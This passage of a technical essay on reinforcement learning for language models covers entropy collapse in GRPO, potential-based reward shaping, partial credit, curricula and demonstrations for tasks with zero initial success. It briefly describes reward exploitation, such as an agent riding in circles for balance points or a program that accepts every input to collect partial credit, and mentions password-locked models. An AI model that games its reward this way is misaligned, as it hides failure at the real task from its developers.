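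Suppose a model has two strategies for a puzzle. It uses the common one in 60 per cent of attempts and receives a reward of 0.5, and it uses the rare one in 1 per cent of attempts and receives a reward of 1. The remaining 39 per cent of attempts are aimless and receive 0. Most groups of eight attempts contain no example of the rare strategy. When such a group mixes common and aimless attempts, GRPO multiplies the common strategy's weight by some factor, divides the aimless attempts' weight by the same factor, and does not change the rare strategy's weight. Each probability is a weight divided by the total, and the total grows, so the rare strategy becomes less likely.

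Once that factor reaches 7.4, the common strategy accounts for 98.6 per cent of attempts and the rare one for 0.22 per cent. The average reward has risen from 0.31 to 0.50, half of what the rare strategy would earn, and looks settled. All eight attempts use the common strategy in 89 per cent of groups, so those groups produce no update. The model has a 30 per cent chance of trying the rare strategy at least once if the prompt comes up 20 more times, compared with 80 per cent at the original rate. Recovery is still possible, because a single rare attempt in a group with seven common ones would have an advantage of 2.65.

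In this example, entropy over the three options falls from 0.72 to 0.08. Without the rare strategy, it would have fallen almost as far, from 0.67 to 0.06, because most of the drop comes from eliminating aimless attempts, which is the purpose of training. So low entropy does not show whether the model has lost anything valuable.

### Which updates lower entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall with a covariance. A network gives each possible token $a$ a score $z_a$ and then converts the scores into probabilities. A small change in the scores changes the probability of $a$ by $\pi(a)\,(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z})$, where the bar is the average under the policy. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

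$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\right).$$

With the plain policy gradient, $\Delta z_a$ is the learning rate times $\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage. Entropy therefore falls when most high-advantage tokens are ones to which the model already assigns high probability, and rises when an unlikely token earns the reward. In a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. A few tokens had much higher values than the rest. At the first step, the top 0.02 per cent averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

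The derivation treats every token's score in every context as a separate adjustable number, but in a real network the scores all depend on shared weights. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang et al., 2025) compared the covariance estimate with the actual entropy changes in three models and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08. The paper's own formula, which also accounts for the entropy at each position and the limit on update size, reached 0.61 to 0.72. It covers penalties as well as rewards. Penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy further, while penalising a likely one raises it. The covariance is therefore a poor guide to individual steps, but under both accounts, rewarding likely choices narrows the policy.

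*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards and penalties don't balance in GRPO, even though its advantages average to zero within a group. The model is consistently more confident in its successful rollouts than in its failures, so the updates that lower entropy are stronger than those that raise it.

### A curve that links entropy to performance

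Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent. When the researchers did nothing to preserve entropy, a simple curve fitted the results:

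$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is the score on validation problems, $H$ is the policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. For the Qwen models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

At zero entropy the formula gives $R = b - a$, which would be the run's ceiling. At entropy $H$, the model can still gain $a(e^H - 1)$. A model that starts at an entropy of 0.5 can gain $0.65a$ in total, and has about 3 per cent of that left when its entropy reaches 0.02. Cui and colleagues conclude that the ceiling comes from running out of entropy and is not an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

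The fit between entropy and score does not show that one causes the other. Both change fast at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve would fit them even if neither affected the other. Learning may stop because entropy has run out, or entropy may stop falling because the model has little left to learn. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data show different patterns. When they deliberately changed entropy, they saw no relationship between its level and performance.

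A more direct reason to expect low entropy to block learning is that it limits the size of the policy gradient. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shen that, without entropy control, the size of the gradient is at most twice the policy entropy, so the gradient must approach zero as entropy does. This is only an upper limit, so high entropy does not guarantee a useful gradient.

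### What happens when trainers preserve entropy

The traditional remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the quantity that training maximises. Cui and colleagues found that multipliers of 0.001 and below had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. Verma had similar trouble and suggested that a fixed bonus can't balance a downward pressure on entropy that varies over the run.

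More selective methods did better. Cui and colleagues propose two. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of the high-covariance tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6 with ordinary GRPO to 40.6, and the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2. The larger model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 16.2 to 30.8. These are large gains for methods that apply to at most one token in 500, although they don't show whether the model solved any new problems.

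Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, offer a broader comparison, with 19 versions of training for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. They identify three influences on entropy:

- **The limit on update size.** With the usual 20 per cent limit, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent in one batch. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent gives unlikely but successful tokens more room, and it prevented collapse. Loosening the lower limit instead made collapse worse, because updates could then push unlikely tokens down further.
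- **Reused data.** Trainers often split a batch of rollouts into parts and update the model after each, so the later parts come from a slightly outdated policy. Going from one update per batch to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018.
- **Variety in the training problems.** Smaller sets of problems, and sets of similar problems, generally led to lower entropy. Even so, a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set of about 17,000.

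The table compares some of their versions on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Version of training | Final entropy | Average success rate | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
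| Four updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Four updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Final entropy varies about 60-fold across the 19 versions, while the average success rate stays between 42 and 45 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem (pass@64), the four versions that ended with entropy below 0.02 averaged 69.4 per cent, and the ten that ended above 0.1 averaged 73.6 per cent, although both groups had the same average success rate, 44.2 per cent. This fits the idea that collapse removes rare solutions without harming common ones. But the versions differ in more than entropy, and on programming and instruction-following, which the training data did not cover, the low-entropy group was slightly ahead on pass@64, by 51.3 to 49.9 per cent.

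Another run applied a bonus only when entropy fell below its starting level. This kept entropy near that level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, ending above that of ordinary GRPO. So a model can improve without losing entropy.

Newer methods control entropy more closely. Li and colleagues set a target entropy for each stage of training and discard rollouts to stay near it. They keep only rollouts with negative advantages when entropy is too low, and only those with positive advantages when it is too high. The best schedule started high and declined slowly to a somewhat lower level. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained the usual way, improvement lasted up to four times as long, and pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50 per cent higher than the baseline's. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* presents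 a method that estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects on entropy roughly cancel. It achieved the best results among the methods compared on six mathematics benchmarks.

These results make it plausible that preserving entropy prolongs learning, but the level of entropy alone does not explain them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that several methods kept entropy moderate but scored much lower than its own method, which shapes how entropy changes over time. A method can also fail to do what its designers intended. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that rare solutions tend to occur where entropy is high, and proposed giving high-entropy tokens a larger advantage. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up collapse, because updates at those positions change entropy the most, in whichever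 direction it is already moving. In Jin and colleagues' comparison of 19 versions, the larger-advantage method ended with an entropy of only 0.017 but had the second-highest average success rate.

### When less randomness helps

Several experiments from 2025 improved models by deliberately reducing their entropy, which suggests that low entropy isn't harmful in itself. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports, from training 13,440 models, that ten steps of minimising entropy on a single problem, without its answer, improved performance more than reinforcement learning with thousands of examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes related work by Agarwal and colleagues. One of their methods leaves the weights unchanged and only sharpens the model's probabilities while it is answering.

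This is probably because the models' most common answers were already right. If a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the same wrong one 40 per cent of the time, making it always give its most common answer raises its score to 100 per cent. If the percentages are reversed, the same change lowers its score to zero.

The results in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. The researchers trained models with rewards assigned by a simulated coin toss, regardless of correctness. Entropy fell when they applied the usual limit on update size. It rose when they removed the limit, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still often improved. When they kept the limit and trained on harder competition problems, that model's accuracy fluctuated with little progress, while two stronger models improved steadily at first. The researchers conclude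 that entropy has no fixed causal effect on performance and that a fall in entropy can accompany either improvement or failure.

Verma's later runs are also evidence against treating low entropy as a fault. With Clip-Cov and a raised upper limit, entropy was much higher than in the first run, but it still drifted down from about 0.73 towards 0.64 as accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 5.6 and 8.4 points. Those sets had only about 36 questions each, so the gains could be noise. Verma judged low entropy to be productive in some other runs. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy went up and down.

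All this is good evidence that a model can score better with less randomness on problems it already solves fairly often. It is weak evidence about whether less randomness helps a model find correct answers it rarely produces, because on a task where nearly every answer is wrong, minimising entropy would most likely make the model settle on a wrong one.

### Behaviour lost and behaviour never found

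In the puzzle example, the model had the better strategy at the start and stopped using it. Preserving entropy could plausibly prevent that. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a real case where longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand led to a more severe collapse during GRPO. The damage was to how often the model wrote correct solutions, rather than to which problems it could solve at all. When the success rate falls below 8.3 per cent, more than half of all groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model loses much of its training signal.

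Entropy collapse cannot explain why a run received no reward from the start. If every rollout fails, GRPO makes no reward update that could narrow the policy. On Prakash and Buvanesh's ten-branch graphs, the lack of reward preceded any loss of entropy. The policy might have been too narrow before training began, or updates from other prompts might narrow it in a mixed run, but preserving the starting entropy would not by itself get such a model any reward.

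Adding randomness does little to help either, because a long solution needs many routine tokens to be right as well as a few unusual ones. Suppose an answer has five difficult choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of going right, and 1,000 routine tokens that are each right 99.9 per cent of the time. More randomness might raise the difficult choices to 5 per cent while lowering the routine tokens to 99 per cent. The chance of getting all five difficult choices right then rises 3,125-fold, but the chance of getting all the routine tokens right falls about 8,500-fold, so the chance of a correct answer, already tiny, falls by nearly two thirds. Randomness confined to the difficult choices would help, but the trainer would have to know where they are. This may partly explain why entropy bonuses failed on the hard mathematics problems that Qu and colleagues studied.

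Developers who keep their rollouts can often tell the two failures apart. If the desired behaviour appears in early rounds and then vanishes, rerunning the training in a way that preserves entropy is a sensible next test. If the behaviour appears in none of the rollouts, they need some other way to produce a first success.

### An experiment to isolate entropy

To show that loss of entropy causes the failure, an experimenter would have to change entropy without changing which behaviours receive rewards. The methods above usually change both. For example, Li and colleagues' filter raises entropy by discarding successful rollouts, which also changes what the model learns from.

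A cleaner test could use a task like the puzzle, a program that identifies the strategy in each rollout, and a model fine-tuned to use the better strategy 1 per cent of the time. The trainer would let entropy fall in half the runs and keep it up in the other half by encouraging varied wording that does not affect the strategy. Within each half, some runs would leave the better strategy's frequency alone, and others would keep it at 1 per cent or more by starting a few rollouts with that strategy's first step. All runs would have the same number of rollouts and updates, with several random seeds for each condition.

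If low entropy itself blocks learning, the low-entropy runs should stall even when the better strategy keeps appearing. If the model fails because the strategy stops appearing, it should learn as long as the strategy keeps appearing, at any level of entropy. The experimenter could then repeat the test with a model that initially has a one-in-a-billion chance of using the better strategy. If preserving entropy let that model learn too, randomness would be far better at finding new solutions than the arithmetic above suggests.

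## Whether partial credit and easier tasks can start learning from zero success

When every rollout fails, a developer can give partial credit, so that some failures score higher than others, or add easier tasks that the model already solves occasionally. Neither method requires showing the model an answer. Each has taken a model from zero success on a task to solving it almost every time, which is strong evidence against the claim that the base model's own samples limit what reinforcement learning can teach it. Both methods have also failed on tasks that looked just as promising.

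### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards the final goal, can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that should ride a bicycle to a destination. If it also earns points for keeping its balance, it may earn the most points by riding in circles, because turning towards the destination risks a fall. A robot footballer that earns points for getting the ball may neglect to score goals.

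Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. They give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which estimates how promising that state is. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Whenever the model moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the trainer adds a reward of

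$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. With $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Going round in a circle therefore earns nothing, which is the intuition that Brown University's slides offer. In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Every rollout on a prompt then gets the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same.

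On a star graph, for example, the potential could be 0.1 for each correct node written so far. A model that writes six correct nodes has collected 0.6 in reward. If it then makes a mistake and finishes its answer, the potential drops to zero and the model loses the 0.6.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general proof. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The added rewards change this to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because the potential $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action stays the best, even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy earn the most reward.

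The proof assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which applies the method to language models, recommends a fixed potential for that reason. Other proofs cover potentials that change, but only if the added rewards still cancel.

This guarantee also limits how much shaping can help on zero-success tasks. Shaping changes the expected reward only by $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the prompt and not on the weights. The gradient is therefore the same with or without shaping, so a gradient that was practically zero stays that way. GRPO gives each rollout a single score, so a failure with six correct nodes would score the same as a failure with none. PPO can make some use of the added rewards, because it may score a step partly by the rewards that follow soon afterwards. But its second network gradually learns to predict the added rewards, and PPO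 then subtracts them out. Potential-based shaping helps more with methods that choose actions by their estimated value, where it works like good initial guesses of those values.

### Partial credit that the model keeps

Partial credit for language models usually goes to the finished answer and is not subtracted later, so it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a task calls for a program that accepts some inputs and rejects others, the score is the fraction of tests passed, and seven of the ten tests call for acceptance. A program that accepts everything always scores 0.7. A serious attempt might pass all ten tests 30 per cent of the time and only two otherwise, for an average of 0.44. Partial credit therefore favours the program that accepts everything, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0 and the serious attempt an average of 0.3.

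Rewards that language models write for other agents carry the same risk. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that two well-known systems for writing such rewards can change which policy is best when the language model gets the reward wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone from a bonus at every step, which can make it worthwhile for an agent to put off finishing. Neither kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

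But this kind of partial credit gives failed rollouts different final scores, so GRPO can compare them even when no rollout succeeds. A developer might use it to get learning started and then remove it before the model converges on a partial solution.

### The DELTA experiment

Sun and colleagues tested that sequence in *RL Grokking Recipe* on DELTA, their collection of programming tasks. The main tasks are based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add a colour to the end and send the robot to another part of the factory. The researchers invented a text-based language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a particular sequence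 of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test puzzles. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was probably below 0.023 per cent. The researchers then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles, with 768 rollouts per step, and compared three kinds of reward.

The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for passing every test. A second run rewarded the share of tests passed. That share rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passed every test. A third run began with this partial reward and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

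The warm-up probably worked by making complete solutions common enough to find. If it left the model with a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the next 450 steps would produce about 35 successes among nearly 346,000 rollouts. Those would be too few to see on a graph of the average reward, but GRPO could reinforce each one. At the reported speed of 1,000 steps in about three days on 16 processors, the flat stretch lasted more than a day. A developer who stopped the run after 400 steps would have seen a curve much like that of the run that never learned.

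A model from another developer, with 14 billion weights, showed the same sudden rise on HAS, and so did the original model on another puzzle family. Another test required models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The starting model already solved a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up, and its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70 per cent near step 200. In one puzzle run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the task.

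The researchers also tried to make the jump happen sooner. They saved successful programs and added up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle. This worked, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Telling the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also worked, but it made training less stable.

The warm-up did not work on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed every test. The researchers conclude that success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the puzzles. Another explanation may be that passing a few more tests doesn't bring a program any closer to passing all of them. We can't tell from this run which explanation is right.

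### Step rewards that depend on a success

Prakash and Buvanesh also rewarded intermediate steps in their star-graph experiment, using two published methods. Neither method got the model to start learning, because both score a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely.

One of them, VinePPO, splits the model's reasoning into steps and gives step $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = V(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i) - V(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i-1),$$

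where $V$ is the average reward of several continuations that the current model writes from that point. Prakash and Buvanesh used three. If all of them fail both before and after the step, the advantage is zero. Even if continuations succeeded one time in 1,000, only 0.6 per cent of steps would have any success among their six continuations. In their runs on the ten-branch graphs, none succeeded. Each round of training took about five times as long with these methods, so the researchers let the runs go on about five times longer, but the success rate stayed at zero.

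The other method, Progress Rewards, has a separate model write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh first used the best of four attempts by the starting model, which never succeeded either. They then tried two helper models that could already solve about 65 and 85 per cent of the ten-branch graphs. About half of the steps now had a non-zero advantage with one helper, and about 60 per cent with the other. The model still didn't learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers were too different from the model in training. A step that lets a capable helper finish the task may be useless to a model that can't do the rest.

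They also tried to make the model's answers more varied by training it to get at least one success in $N$ attempts. The chance of that is pass@$N$, and for a success rate of $p$ its gradient is

$$N(1-p)^{N-1}\,\nabla p.$$

When $p$ is close to zero, this is $N$ times the ordinary gradient, so it points in the same direction and vanishes when the ordinary gradient does. The published method also gives failures a large negative weight when a prompt's failure rate is close to 1. With no successes to balance them, these negative weights drove the model to repeat itself. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the repetition, but the success rate remained zero.

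Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several of these methods, but simple programming errors are unlikely to explain the failure, because all the methods worked on the easier three-branch graphs. They did not try the kind of partial credit that worked on the HAS puzzles. A program could score each path by its number of correct nodes, which would not require any complete success. The experiment therefore shows that step rewards fail when they depend on reaching the goal, but not whether other partial credit could have worked.

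### Choosing easier tasks

Ordinary training with an all-or-nothing reward succeeded on the ten-branch graphs when half of the training set was graphs with five branches of five nodes. When Prakash and Buvanesh instead mixed in graphs with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two nodes, the average reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped there, because the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

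Part of the reason may be that, after training with two-branch graphs, the model often explored two branches in its written reasoning and then committed to an answer. But following two of ten branches correctly would find the right tip about one time in five and earn some reward, so the model was probably also making mistakes along the longer branches. On graphs with two-node branches, it could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never had to follow a long branch or go back and try another.

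The five-by-five graphs required both. One of the helper models described above, trained only on these graphs, could solve about 65 per cent of the ten-branch graphs. Training on the easier task therefore taught much of what the hard task required. Practice on shorter branches may have made each step more reliable. The chance of complete success would then rise much more than the reliability of each step, as in the ten-step example.

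Because it's hard to know in advance which easier tasks will transfer, Prakash and Buvanesh suggest using all of them. When they mixed the three easier sizes and the hard one in equal parts, the model learned to solve all four. They leave open whether this extends to mathematics or programming. Qu and colleagues found that easy mathematics problems could hinder learning on hard ones.

DELTA offers a closer comparison, because two sets of easier puzzles were about equally hard for existing models. Sun and colleagues trained their model first on three basic puzzle families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. REGEX puzzles involve checking whether a tape matches a pattern of colours. COMPR puzzles involve reading the tape as a binary number, with blue for 1 and red for 0, and checking whether it is at least a given value, such as 27. The model mastered HAS almost completely after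 training on REGEX, but stalled at a low success rate after COMPR.

The researchers attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since REGEX and HAS both require finding patterns in a sequence, while COMPR requires arithmetic comparison. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on one family that helped and one that didn't. The results more strongly support the narrower conclusion that difficulty alone is a poor guide to which tasks will help.

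In the bouncing-ball programs, the model trained on six features separately, such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. It then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two features, up from almost none before training, although it had never practised the combinations. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with unusual, perfectly repeating motion. Combining features mostly means joining pieces of code that the model can already write, while the repeating problems seem to require a new idea.

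### Why a long plateau can end suddenly

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for delayed jumps. In its simplified task, a small network receives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order. The network can already carry out a single operation, but has to learn which one to look up at each step. It gets a reward only if the final state is correct.

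If all problems have the same length $L$, the network provably learns to solve them when $L is small. Beyond a certain length, the gradient at the start of training shrinks exponentially with $L$, so reinforcement learning has almost no signal to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning still works on longer problems because it gives the network the correct state after every step.

A mixture of lengths changes the outcome. Let $\Delta$ be, roughly, the chance of getting one step right. (More precisely, it is the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one.) Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on problems of length $L$ is about $\Delta^L$, and the strength of the training signal is proportional to

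$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The first factor keeps the signal tiny while complete solutions are rare, and the second factor shrinks it once the network has few mistakes left to correct. The table shows the success rate $\Delta^L$ for three lengths.

| Chance of getting one step right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 10% |
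| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

On the 45-step problems, gradual improvement at single steps therefore looks like a long plateau followed by a jump. The table simplifies the theory by using the same $\Delta$ for every length. In Huang and colleagues' network, $\Delta$ is lower on longer problems because there are more operations to confuse with the right one.

Because of that difference, the size of the gap between lengths matters. If the next length is only a few times longer, it starts to produce useful successes while the network is still learning from the shorter one, so progress is smooth. If the gap is large, the network has nearly perfected the short problems before the long ones produce any useful signal. Training on the short problems still makes each step slightly more reliable, but they now provide very little signal, and the network's score on them hardly changes. After a long period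 of this slow improvement, the success rate on the long problems reaches about 1 per cent and then climbs quickly to 99 per cent.

In simulations, training on a mixture of problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps led to steady progress from one length to the next. When the mixture had only 5-step and 35-step problems, success on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when real language models multiplied whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. In mixtures with small gaps, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one. In mixtures with large gaps, such as three, six and nine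 digits, accuracy plateaued for a long time and remained at zero on the longest numbers. The zero score in the five-digit run therefore resulted from the choice of training problems and does not show that the model was incapable of five-digit multiplication.

The theory varies only the number of steps. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, hard problems may also need rare knowledge or different kinds of reasoning, such as planning, which practice on shorter problems might not provide. The theory also doesn't directly cover the jump on HAS, where the model started learning from partial credit. But complete success on HAS also depends on getting many things right at once, so the same arithmetic could explain why the improvement was invisible for so long.

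### Curricula for mathematics

Competition mathematics has no obvious difficulty setting, such as the number of digits, so a developer has to measure how hard each problem is for a particular model. In the June 2026 study *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai and colleagues gave each model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon the first correct answer appeared. They then ran GRPO on a range chosen to include as many of the hardest problems as possible while keeping enough solvable ones to provide a training signal. They did this for three rounds, measuring the difficulty again before each new round.

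Across five models and three benchmarks, the number of problems that a model failed in all 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 others that their base models had solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by half a point on average, whereas the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points.

This is weaker evidence for easier tasks than it first appears. Before each round of GRPO, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model had written for problems at or beyond the edge of the trained model's ability. Their method differs from ordinary training in both its choice of problems and its use of a teacher, so the gain could come from either. For one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, ordinary training did better at pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks.

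Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length could cause this. If so, part of the improvement may come from the model finishing its answers sooner.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is a much larger test of easier tasks. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For its main training, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Many translations were inaccurate, and some of the resulting statements may have been false. A false statement would be a zero-success task for a system that could only try to prove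 it, so the trainer randomly set either a proof or a disproof as the goal.

When AlphaProof can't prove a new problem even after an extensive search, it can train with reinforcement learning on simplified, generalised and otherwise related versions generated by another model. This often leads to a proof of the original. This training raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over a search that used 12 processor-hours per problem, on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and on a test set from the Putnam university competition.

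The comparison is unequal because training on variants used up to hundreds of processor-days per problem. A longer search might have solved some of the same problems. But a 360-fold increase in search, from two processor-minutes to 12 processor-hours, had added only a little over 10 points, so search alone was becoming an inefficient way to improve. At the 2024 Olympiad, after several days of computation, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest.

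Variants also avoid some of the guesswork in choosing easier tasks, because a variant made from the target problem is more likely to need the same steps than another problem of suitable difficulty. Hubert and colleagues still found that results depended on the quality and number of variants.

### When each remedy works

Partial credit and easier tasks can help for the same reason. Let $q$ be the average partial score, or the success rate on the easier tasks, and let $p$ be the success rate on the hard task. A small update of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises $q$ fastest changes the logarithm of $p$ by about

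$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta q \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

If this is positive, each such update multiplies $p$ by a factor greater than 1, even when $p$ is too small to measure. If it is zero or negative, the model can get better at earning partial credit or solving easy tasks without getting closer to solving the hard one.

Partial credit therefore has to reward progress towards the full solution. Shortcuts, such as accepting every input, should not easily raise the partial score, and the developer should switch to the real goal when that score stops rising. Easier tasks have to teach steps that the hard task needs, as REGEX did for HAS, and the jump in difficulty to the hard task must not be large.

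A developer who has one correct solution to the hard task can check this without training on that solution, by measuring how likely the model is to write it before and after the warm-up. If the solution's log-probability rises from −30 to −20, the model has become about 22,000 times as likely to write it, although the model would still fail nearly every time. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence, because the model may be moving towards a different correct solution.

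## Whether demonstrations and hints can supply the first success

A developer who has a correct solution to a hard task can use it to train the model as well as to measure progress. The model can imitate the solution before reinforcement learning starts, learn from it alongside its own rollouts, or read part of it and finish the rest. Each method can produce a success on a task where the model's own sampling never does, but it is harder to get the model to succeed later without help.

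### Three ways to use a solution

Imitation directly raises the probability of a solution, however unlikely the model was to write it. One demonstration was often enough to unlock the password-locked models, because they already had the skill. Human solutions to hard mathematics problems are less suitable because, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) points out, they can be terse and unlike the model's own reasoning. A model that imitates them may memorise the text without learning how to find such a solution.

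The trainer can instead put the outside solution into a GRPO group. If the model's seven rollouts fail and the eighth answer is a correct outside solution, the rewards differ and the group produces an update. But the policy gradient assumes that the current policy wrote every answer. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by its probability under the model, divided by its probability under the source. A token with a probability of 90 per cent under the source and 0.1 per cent under the model gets a weight of about 0.001, so the model learns least from the steps it is least likely to produce itself, which are the ones it needs to learn. Without the correction, the update pushes the model hard towards text that has a very low probability under its current policy, which can destabilise training.

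In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by building a correct answer that suits the model. When all eight rollouts fail, their method generates one more answer. For each token, it lists the most likely options from the model in training and from a teacher model that is given the expert solution. It then samples from the tokens on both lists, in proportion to the probabilities the model in training assigns them. If the lists overlap too little, the method lengthens the teacher's list, and if that fails, it samples from the model in training alone. If the finished answer passes the checker, it replaces one of the failures. The method supplied a correct answer for up to 80 per cent of all-failure groups, and they report better results than with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, general reasoning and agent tasks.

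A hint shortens the part of the task that the model has to find. In the ten-step example, a model with a 0.2 chance per step completes the task about once in ten million attempts. If it can read the first five steps, it succeeds once in 3,125. If training then makes the last five steps reliable, the model only has to find the first five when the hint is removed. It would then succeed once in 3,125 attempts without the hint, and a run of 768,000 rollouts would produce about 246 successes. This works only if the model can continue from its own first five steps as well as from those in the hint, which it can't do if it has learned to depend on the hint.

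### Hard problems and remedies that did not help

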